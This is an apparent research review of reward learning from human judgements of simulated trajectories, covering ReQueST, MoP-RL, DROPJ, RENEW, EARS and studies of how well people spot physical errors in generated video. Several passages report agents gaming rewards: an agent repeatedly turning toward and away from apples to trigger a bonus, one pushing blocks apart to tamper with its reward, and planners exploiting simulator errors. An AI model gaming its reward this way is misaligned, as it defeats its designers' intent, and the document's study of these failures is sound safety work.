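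Rahtz and colleagues compared their agent with one trained by R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward. At the cliff edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. When the researchers removed every trajectory with a fall, trained a new simulator and collected new sketches, the finished agent was about as safe as before. It could learn from the sketches that being near the edge was bad, even though the simulator's training data contained no falls.

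The ReQueST agent was safer than the standard agent but performed somewhat worse. It ate two of the three apples on average, and the standard agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

A second version of the arena had walls and two red blocks. The distance between the blocks set the standard agent's reward, so the agent could tamper with its reward by pushing them apart. It did so and hardly learned to collect apples. The ReQueST agent took its reward from the sketches, in which people had marked closeness to a block as unsafe. It was the only agent that could do the task, though it still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

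### What the contractors could not teach

The learned reward was not enough to make the agent eat. Since the sketches rewarded closeness to an apple, the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a rule by hand. The agent received a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which normally meant that it had just eaten the apple in front of it. (The reward model used a scale from −1 to 1.)

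The agent sometimes triggered the bonus another way, by approaching an apple, turning sharply away so that the predicted reward fell, then turning back and repeating this. This reward hacking exploited the part of the reward that the researchers wrote themselves. The reward model received one frame at a time, so it could not detect that an apple had just vanished. A model with some memory might have made the rule unnecessary.

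Contractors also had to label clips that were too blurred to understand. In the dynamics model's output, apples sometimes shimmered in and out of view, and over long sequences the scene could dissolve into patches of colour. The instructions told contractors to draw 0 when they couldn't tell what was happening, the same height as for a view with no apple in it. Christiano and colleagues discarded "can't tell" answers, but here the reward model was trained on them as if they meant "neutral". A cliff edge too blurred to recognise would therefore get the same label as a harmless view.

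Rahtz and colleagues report that heights varied between the contractors' sketches, mostly because people found distances hard to judge and the blurry frames made this harder. The researchers also looked for sketches that a trained reward model fitted badly, corrected the ones that were wrong, and repeated this until they found no more problems.

The study used one contractor per round, so it could not measure whether different people would draw the same curve for the same imagined clip. The twenty people who explored the arena supplied data for the simulator but no judgements. A direct test would replay the actions from 100 real recordings in the simulator and have five people sketch curves for both sets of videos. If people agreed on the recordings but not on the imagined versions, the difference would show how much the simulator reduces agreement. Without such a test, there is no estimate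 of how much disagreement methods for merging many people's labels would have to handle.

The low number of accidents also excludes some of the development work. Rahtz and colleagues could not predict an agent's performance well from its reward model's error on held-back sketches, so they chose the model's settings by running agents in the actual arena. They point out that nobody could do this with a dangerous real-world task. Planning was also slow, taking 15 minutes for an episode of about 15 seconds with 50 machines working in parallel.

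The approach also requires that people can explore safely and that dangers have warning signs. People can visit and label the area near a cliff edge, but there is no similar warning when a robot holds a china cup over a stone floor, because the cup is safe until it slips. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training the simulator on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises.

Of the 170 hours of human work, 94% went into the simulator. That is a lot of work for a single task, but a team could reuse the simulator to teach the agent another task in the same arena, which might need only a few more hours of sketches. Agent performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches.

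### Comparing plans the agent did not carry out

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, went back to comparisons. In their method, MoP-RL, a person chooses between two simulated trajectories instead of labelling every step. This requires no extra simulation, because the agent already simulates many trajectories in order to plan.

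To plan, the agent draws a batch of random action sequences, predicts where each would lead and scores the results with the current reward model. It then draws a new batch that resembles the best sequences, and repeats this several times before it acts. Early batches contain a wide mixture of behaviour, while the last contains the behaviour that the reward model currently scores highest. At one random moment in each episode, MoP-RL saves trajectories from all the batches, then asks the labeller to compare the pairs with the highest information gain. If the reward model has learned something wrong, the labeller should be able to see it in the last batch.

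The table compares MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which learns from real trajectories. MoP-RL used its early rollouts, or runs in the environment, to train its simulator, while PEBBLE used them for its agent's initial search for variety. The maze results are the share of 16 attempts that reached the goal, and the results for a robot arm that scratches an itch are the average true reward over four attempts.

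| Task | Comparisons | Method | Early rollouts | Later rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 81% |
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% |
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 24 | 56% |
| Maze, coordinates | 60 | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
| Maze, images | 1,000 | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
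| Scratching | 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | −46.1 |
| Scratching | 80 | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs far less interaction with the environment. In the coordinate maze, this is true only if the simulator's rollouts are not counted. MoP-RL used 1,030 rollouts in total to reach 100%, and PEBBLE used 350. If both methods could reuse their early rollouts for every new user, each method would have used 1,150 rollouts after five users. In the image maze, MoP-RL did better than PEBBLE with fewer rollouts, even counting the simulator's.

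A few imperfect demonstrations helped considerably. The program learned to copy them, then ran the copy inside the simulator with varying amounts of random movement. Treating runs with less random movement as better gave the reward model thousands of potential comparisons without a labeller. With ten demonstrations, success in the image maze rose from 25% to 69%. In the coordinate maze, two demonstrations and 18 later rollouts were enough to reach 100% success.

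MoP-RL's comparisons suit people better than ReQueST's step-by-step labels, but Liu and colleagues did not test them with people. A program that never made mistakes chose between the trajectories and skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. The results support the method of generating pairs but do not show whether a person could judge them.

### Letting the user drive

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) criticise ReQueST and MoP-RL for keeping people waiting. Each round must generate clips, collect labels and retrain the reward model before the next can start, and the searches need a lot of computation. In their own method, DROPJ, a user plays inside the learned simulator for a few minutes and deliberately does dangerous things. The program cuts the trajectories into clips and pairs them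 at random, so the user can answer all the questions in one sitting.

The experiments used Car Racing and a harder version with potholes and other cars. For each pair of clips, people judge whether each clip is safe, and they give a preference only if both are. A safe clip automatically beats an unsafe one, and the label also records the reason. With one suggested choice of weights, a clip that wins on safety gets μ = 1, while a clip preferred for an ordinary reason, such as a faster car, gets μ = 0.75.

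Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 fits best when the two clips' scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, whereas with a label of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. When the model predicts 50%, a safety label changes it twice as much as an ordinary preference does. This shows that safety labels have a stronger effect during training, which Kazantzidis and colleagues present as a proof that the reward model puts safety first. How safe the agent becomes also depends on which dangers the clips contain and how accurate the simulator is. If both clips are unsafe, this version records a tie, even if one car touches the grass and the other drives on it throughout. A version with several reasons can rank a crash as more serious than driving on grass.

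In tests with real users, clips from the users' own driving took much less computing time than the alternatives and sometimes led to better agents. In the simulator, preferences worked substantially better than other kinds of feedback. Adding safety reasons could make the agent significantly safer, though sometimes its performance or another kind of safety got worse.

Kazantzidis and colleagues used real people partly because they think a program could not have done the labelling. The game's reward function scores the actual state of the game, and an imagined picture of a car on a road has no underlying game state to score. This objection also weakens the earlier Car Racing results, which relied on a simulated labeller.

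A user who drives can show the dangers they think of, but doesn't know what the reward model will get wrong. On Reddy and colleagues' flat square, the error was in a corner beyond the goal, where a player would have had no reason to go. DROPJ collects all its clips before the reward model exists, so it cannot search for such errors afterwards. A team could combine the two approaches by letting the user drive first and then showing them a few clips that the finished reward model rates highly.

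### Judging generated video

Newer simulators produce much more convincing pictures. In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) adapted a video generator to predict what three cameras around a robot arm would see, including one on its wrist. They trained it on about 95,000 recordings from 564 scenes, and it can keep a scene consistent for more than 20 seconds. They then ran an existing robot policy in the simulator and varied its behaviour by rewording its instructions or changing the arm's starting position.

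People marked each imagined attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers kept 25 to 50 successes from the 400 attempts at each task and trained the policy to copy them. Its success rate on unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. This is good evidence that human judgements of imagined video can improve a robot policy, but the method doesn't train a reward model. It discards the failures, roughly nine in ten attempts, which could have helped train a reward model to identify behaviour to avoid.

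The improvement was mainly in following instructions. The simulator predicted fairly well whether the robot would go for the right object, but it was less accurate about collisions and sliding objects. It also tended to underestimate how often the robot would succeed. Guo and colleagues do not expect the simulator to be accurate enough to improve how the robot handles tasks it already knows.

Other recent work also compares imagined videos, but for a different purpose. *Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026) uses a multimodal model instead of a person to compare possible futures. The model sees each pair in both orders, and its answers are used to train the simulator. *WorldReward* (2026) uses human preferences between videos that different simulators made from the same commands. People judge whether each video follows the commands, how good it looks and how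 natural the motion is.

Realism labels cannot replace judgements of behaviour. A flawless video of a robot knocking over a child should be rated high for realism and low for conduct. If people are asked only "Which is better?", some may reject a clip because the robot behaves badly and others because its hand passes through a cup. A reward model trained on both kinds of answer would penalise the robot for errors in the video. A separate button for impossible events would distinguish these two reasons, and the flagged clips could then help to correct the simulator. *RENEW* (2026) attempts this correction with preference labels.

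## When a simulated transition could not happen

People who judge imagined clips may have to compare a possible behaviour with an impossible one. Suppose a robot has to get out of a maze and receives a reward of −1 for each step. A learned simulator produces two clips with the same start and exit. In one, the robot walks around the walls and gets out in 7 steps, and in the other it passes through a wall and gets out in 3. The returns are −7 and −3, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person prefers the impossible route with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%.

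*RENEW*, which describes this pair of routes, warns that such answers can reinforce the simulator's mistake. Whether they do depends on what the reward model learns from them and which simulator the robot uses to plan.

### A correct preference for an impossible route

The person may be right, since they want the robot out quickly and 3 steps would be quicker than 7. If the reward model assigns −1 to each step, it has learned the intended reward. A robot that plans with this reward takes the 7-step route, the shortest one that exists, if its simulator is accurate, but walks into the wall and stays there if it uses the faulty simulator. The mistake is in the dynamics model, and further answers about which route is better won't correct it, because they train only the reward model.

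The answer can still harm a reward model that scores actions. The step into the wall gets credit along with the rest of the preferred clip, so a neural network could learn to reward walking into that wall and would still do so after somebody fixed the simulator.

A simulator can also show a safe outcome for an action that is dangerous in reality. Suppose a robot can cross a wet floor or walk around it. In the simulator it always crosses safely, but the real robot would fall half the time. The person watching values a quick crossing at 5, the longer way round at 3 and a fall at −20. They prefer the clip of the crossing, which is sensible given what they saw.

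A reward model that scores actions gives 5 to stepping onto the wet floor. Correcting the simulator doesn't change that score, so the robot still crosses. A reward model that scores outcomes gives 5 to standing on the far side after a quick crossing. With the corrected simulator, the average value of crossing is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−20) = −7.5

and the robot takes the longer way round. This works only if people have labelled falls in other clips, because the faulty simulator never shows one on the wet floor.

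Anyone can spot the error when a simulated robot passes through a wall. The error in the wet-floor clip is harder to find because the clip looks normal, so a viewer would have to be familiar with the floor or watch a real robot on it.

### How planning finds a simulator's errors

Model exploitation occurs when an agent scores highly by relying on transitions that its simulator predicts wrongly. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes an early case. An agent trained inside a learned copy of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, and it found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. Policies trained in such a simulator usually reached the perfect score of 2,100 there, but they did worse than a random policy in the real game.

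Planning selects for errors that raise the score. In the maze, the planner uses a false gap in a wall because it shortens the route. A false wall does less damage, because it makes a route longer and the planner goes another way.

A simulator with good average accuracy on recorded data can still be wrong about the situations a new policy reaches. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy trained inside a simulator of a team battle game with ten heroes. The simulator was well calibrated on the recordings it was trained on, but in games played by the new policy, it predicted that 1.79 times as many defensive towers would fall as actually did. The remedy was to keep adding real games to the simulator's training data, so that it learned about the situations the policy had started to reach.

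*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) reports that learned reward functions are unreliable on physically impossible transitions, because these lie outside their training data. A planner whose simulated path goes through a wall may therefore rely on both a false transition and a reward that nobody has checked.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

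in the simulator: return of A > return of B

in reality: return of B > return of A

Suppose A goes through the wall and B goes around it, in episodes of at most 60 steps. The simulated returns are −3 for A and −7 for B. The real returns are −60 for A and −7 for B, so B ranks above A instead of below it.

The paper proves that on large sets of policies such a reversal always exists, unless the simulator ranks every policy exactly as reality does or gives them all the same value. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Even tiny reversals count, and the proof doesn't show that an agent will find one, so an imperfect simulator can still be useful. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out a relaxed form of exploitation.

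Reward hacking has the same definition, with two reward functions in place of the simulator and reality. The paper shows that whenever a wrong simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse it too, even with correct transitions. If a robot keeps walking into a wall, its builders can't tell from that behaviour alone whether it has a false map or a reward for touching walls.

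Many algorithms guard against exploitation of model errors by lowering the predicted return wherever several dynamics models disagree, or by ending the simulated run there. *RENEW* argues that this also keeps the agent away from unfamiliar routes that may be good. Collecting more real transitions would help, but collecting near-crashes and falls is dangerous.

### Asking which clip is more plausible

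*RENEW* trains the dynamics model itself on human preferences. The labeller picks the more physically plausible of two clips, regardless of which robot did better. In the maze, a labeller who prefers the 3-step route as a way out can still judge it physically implausible.

The method replaces a clip's total reward with its log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the simulator gives to each transition:

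L = ln p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + ln p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + …

The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss stay the same. In the experiments each clip was a single transition, so the predicted probability that a labeller will find clip 1 more plausible is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the two transitions. Suppose the robot steps towards a wall, and the simulator assigns a 60% chance to ending up on the other side and a 30% chance to staying put. The predicted probability that a labeller will find staying put more plausible is then 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. If the labeller does choose staying put, the loss is 1.10. If training changes the chance of ending up on the other side to 10% and the chance of staying put to 80%, the predicted probability rises to 89% and the loss falls to 0.12.

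A label constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two transitions shown. Probabilities of 1% and 8% would therefore give the same loss as any other pair in that ratio, even with the other 91% on some third outcome. But the simulator generates the transitions to be compared, so a likely third outcome would soon appear in a new question.

Viewers can also judge whether a transition is plausible more easily than how probable it is. They can confirm that a ball may bounce off a post to the left or the right, but not that it goes left 70% of the time. The method therefore suits errors that break an obvious rule, and *RENEW* describes its aim in the same way.

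Learning a whole simulator this way takes a very large number of labels, because a comparison gives at most one bit of information while an observed transition gives the whole next state. On four small grid games, about a million labels produced simulators at least as accurate as those trained on 1,000 observed transitions. In a 5 × 5 sliding-tile puzzle, the error was 0.01 with the labels and 0.66 with the transitions, but in the box-pushing game Sokoban the errors were nearly equal. At the 2017 rate of 5,000 labels in five hours, collecting a million would take 1,000 hours.

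Repairing an existing simulator takes much less work. *RENEW* trains three dynamics models and selects more questions about the starting states where their predictions disagree. After each round of answers, it retrains the models and measures the disagreement again. In one experiment, the models first learned from 500 recorded transitions each, then from 1,600 labels. The table gives the percentage of maze transitions they predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

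| Maze | Before repair | Random questions | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, 100,000 labels on randomly chosen transitions raised a pretrained simulator's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while targeted labels lowered it to 0.026. The increase may have come from retraining on clips of familiar situations, which could overwrite predictions that were already correct. On two control tasks with continuous states, however, random questions gave lower errors than targeted ones when each question offered two candidates. *RENEW* suggests that disagreement between models is a noisier sign of error in these tasks.

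Even at 97.2% accuracy, a planner may still find errors to exploit. In a maze with 60 open cells and four possible moves in each, 2.8% of the 240 transitions is about seven, and a single false gap can create a shortcut, depending on which wall it is in. The experiments measured prediction error and disagreement, but did not test whether a planner still found shortcuts after the repair.

All the labels came from a synthetic oracle, a program that had access to the true next state and picked whichever candidate was closer to it. It could therefore correct errors that a human labeller would miss, such as a door opening when the labeller couldn't tell it was locked, or the error in the clip of the wet floor.

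### How well people spot physical errors

*RENEW* assumes that people recognise gross violations immediately and effortlessly. Studies of generated video suggest that violations can be harder to spot, although many of the errors in those videos are subtler than a robot passing through a wall.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, showed 16 untrained viewers equal numbers of real and generated clips, having selected the generated ones because they contained clear physical errors. The viewers judged whether each clip looked realistic, and gave over 12,000 answers. They called real clips realistic more often than generated ones, by 25 to 37 percentage points for clips shown from an outside view and 48 to 62 points for first-person clips, depending on the video generator. With equal numbers of both, the share of correct answers is 50% plus half the difference, so viewers were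 right about 62–69% of the time for the outside view and 74–81% for the first-person view.

Zhang and colleagues call this reliable detection, and it was better than the best of ten vision-language models tested as judges, which reached differences of 19 and 10 points. But 70% accuracy is poor for training labels. By the information measure used earlier, each such label carries 0.12 bits, so 1,600 of them would be worth about 190 perfect ones. Comparing two versions of one event directly might be easier than judging clips singly, and the plain graphics of a maze might also make the task easier.

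Attention is part of the problem. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips. The viewers correctly judged whether a clip was AI-generated 66% of the time overall and 71% of the time for physics scenes. These figures measure how well people detect artificial video, which they can also recognise by its texture or style.

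The same people watched other clips only to describe what happened. One generated clip showed a burning stick popping a balloon while, elsewhere in the picture, one stick turned into two. Viewers asked to describe the clip looked mostly at the balloon, while those checking for fakes looked more at the sticks. In another clip, viewers who failed to spot the fake had looked away from the error. These are single examples, but they suggest that someone judging a robot's behaviour could easily miss a cup that moves before the gripper touches it.

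Even an attentive viewer can miss a change that happens out of sight. *IntPhys* (2018), a set of test videos, includes scenes in which the number of objects changes behind a screen. To notice, a viewer has to remember how many objects there were before, and *IntPhys* notes that people are known to fail when they must track more than four objects at once.

Checking generated robot videos for physical errors may require specialists. For *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), four annotators with robotics experience checked about 2,000 generated clips for six types of physical error and for whether the robot followed its instruction. The errors were often brief and occupied a small part of the picture. Chu and colleagues then trained an automated scorer on these ratings and used it to test 13 video generators. All 13 did worst on whether contact caused the right movement and whether objects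 had proper support, both of which grasping and pushing depend on. By the scorer's count, the three best generators still broke the contact rule in 14–17% of clips.

People don't fully agree with each other either. *WorldModelBench* (2025), which *RENEW* cites as evidence that humans judge violations reliably, collected 67,000 labels from 65 people and reports 70% pairwise agreement, though its labels cover more than physics. In *MotionInsight* (2026), 21 annotators with experience in video research reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74 for physical plausibility, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Training and clear categories may help, but the two papers' tasks are too different to compare directly.

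### Comparing totals that need not be possible

A question about goals doesn't have to show any transitions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method in which people compare summaries of whole trajectories. For a pandemic policy, they might choose between few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. Nobody has to show that a policy could produce either result.

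First, two language models in the roles of a stakeholder and a facilitator discuss the task and write a small set of measurable features as short programs. They also guess the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over a trajectory. EARS then creates imagined trajectories by drawing every total independently and uniformly from its range. A trajectory here is only a list of totals:

score = w₁ × total₁ + w₂ × total₂ + …

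The answers determine the weights w. The two trajectories in a pair may differ in at most two features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this limit to make the choice easier to think about, and it also simplifies the arithmetic because features with equal totals cancel out. Suppose one option has 30 more critical cases and the other has 10 more weeks of lockdown. Choosing the lockdown implies that 30 cases count for more than 10 weeks. If the same person prefers the cases when the difference in lockdown is 20 weeks, 30 cases are worth somewhere between 10 and 20 weeks. The program draws many candidate pairs and asks about the one on which plausible sets of weights disagree most.

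The tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing for diabetes, and self-driving cars on a motorway, with two reward functions for each. The researchers scored each learned reward by using it to rank 500 real trajectories from the simulators and comparing that ranking with the true one. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.73 means about 87% of pairs are in the right order.

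With 2,000 simulated labels that included random errors, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic goals and 0.74 and 0.71 on the insulin goals. It scored 0.90 on traffic when the only goal was a high average speed. These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because the labels carried information about the test. The true reward functions score real transitions and cannot score a list of totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute labeller to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories that they later used for the test.

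In a second set of experiments, a language model answered the questions after reading a description of the goals. The table compares these results with reward functions that a language model wrote directly from the same description.

| Goal | EARS with language-model labels | Reward written directly |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules when infections are low | 0.32 | Below 0.2 |
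| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Insulin, mainly health risk | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Insulin, mainly cost | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Each result is the average of three runs. The description was more detailed than a stakeholder would be likely to write, because the language model that produced it was given the true reward function. With a more realistic description, EARS still led clearly on the first insulin goal (0.85 against 0.27), but it did worse than direct writing on the first traffic goal.

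The results depended largely on the features. When the program drew totals of the raw measurements instead, the insulin scores fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. Many of those measurements had nothing to do with any goal, so questions about them wasted labels.

EARS also matched or beat methods that learned from real trajectories. But those methods used neural networks, raw observations and randomly chosen pairs, while EARS used designed features, a weighted sum and selected questions. The result therefore shows that a method can learn from impossible totals, but not whether they are as good as real ones under equal conditions. The researchers did not train agents on the learned rewards or ask people any questions. They left for a future study whether people can reason about trajectories that could never occur.

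### When an impossible comparison is still useful

Comparing behaviours that could not happen can separate features that always occur together in practice. For example, once the Hopper robot moved both fast and high, its clips no longer separated the labellers who wanted speed from those who wanted height. If the totals for speed and height were set independently, a comparison could offer more speed with less height, whether or not the robot can move that way, and the two groups would answer differently.

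An answer about an impossible outcome is useful only if the same trade-off applies to possible outcomes. A weighted sum builds in this assumption because it gives every extra critical case the same weight. But if a hospital has 100 beds, the hundred-and-first patient may matter far more than the fiftieth. Answers comparing 1,000 patients with 2,000 would then give the wrong weight for a decision between 50 and 60. Such questions are common when the guessed ranges are too wide. If real totals stay below 100 and the range extends to 10,000, only one random draw in 100 falls within the real range.

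People may also try to explain an odd combination. Someone who sees a strict lockdown together with thousands of critical cases could conclude that lockdowns don't work and choose the other option for that reason. The program would record a dislike of lockdowns, although the person chose based on a belief about their effects. The instructions could ask people to treat both results as given, but nobody has tested whether people would be able to do so.

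People judging clips also need a separate way to flag impossible events, because a viewer who rejects the clip of the robot in the wall may not object to the robot leaving quickly. The question about the robot's behaviour could then ask which result would be better if both had happened as shown. In the eye-tracking study, where people looked depended on their task, so it would be safer to collect the two answers on separate viewings.

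After repairing the simulator, a team would also need to decide which old preferences to keep. It could replay the recorded actions in the corrected simulator. If a clip comes out the same, its label is still valid. If the robot now stops at the wall or slips on the wet floor, a preference for the old outcome may still be valid for a reward model that scores outcomes. For a model that scores actions, people would have to watch the new clip and answer again.
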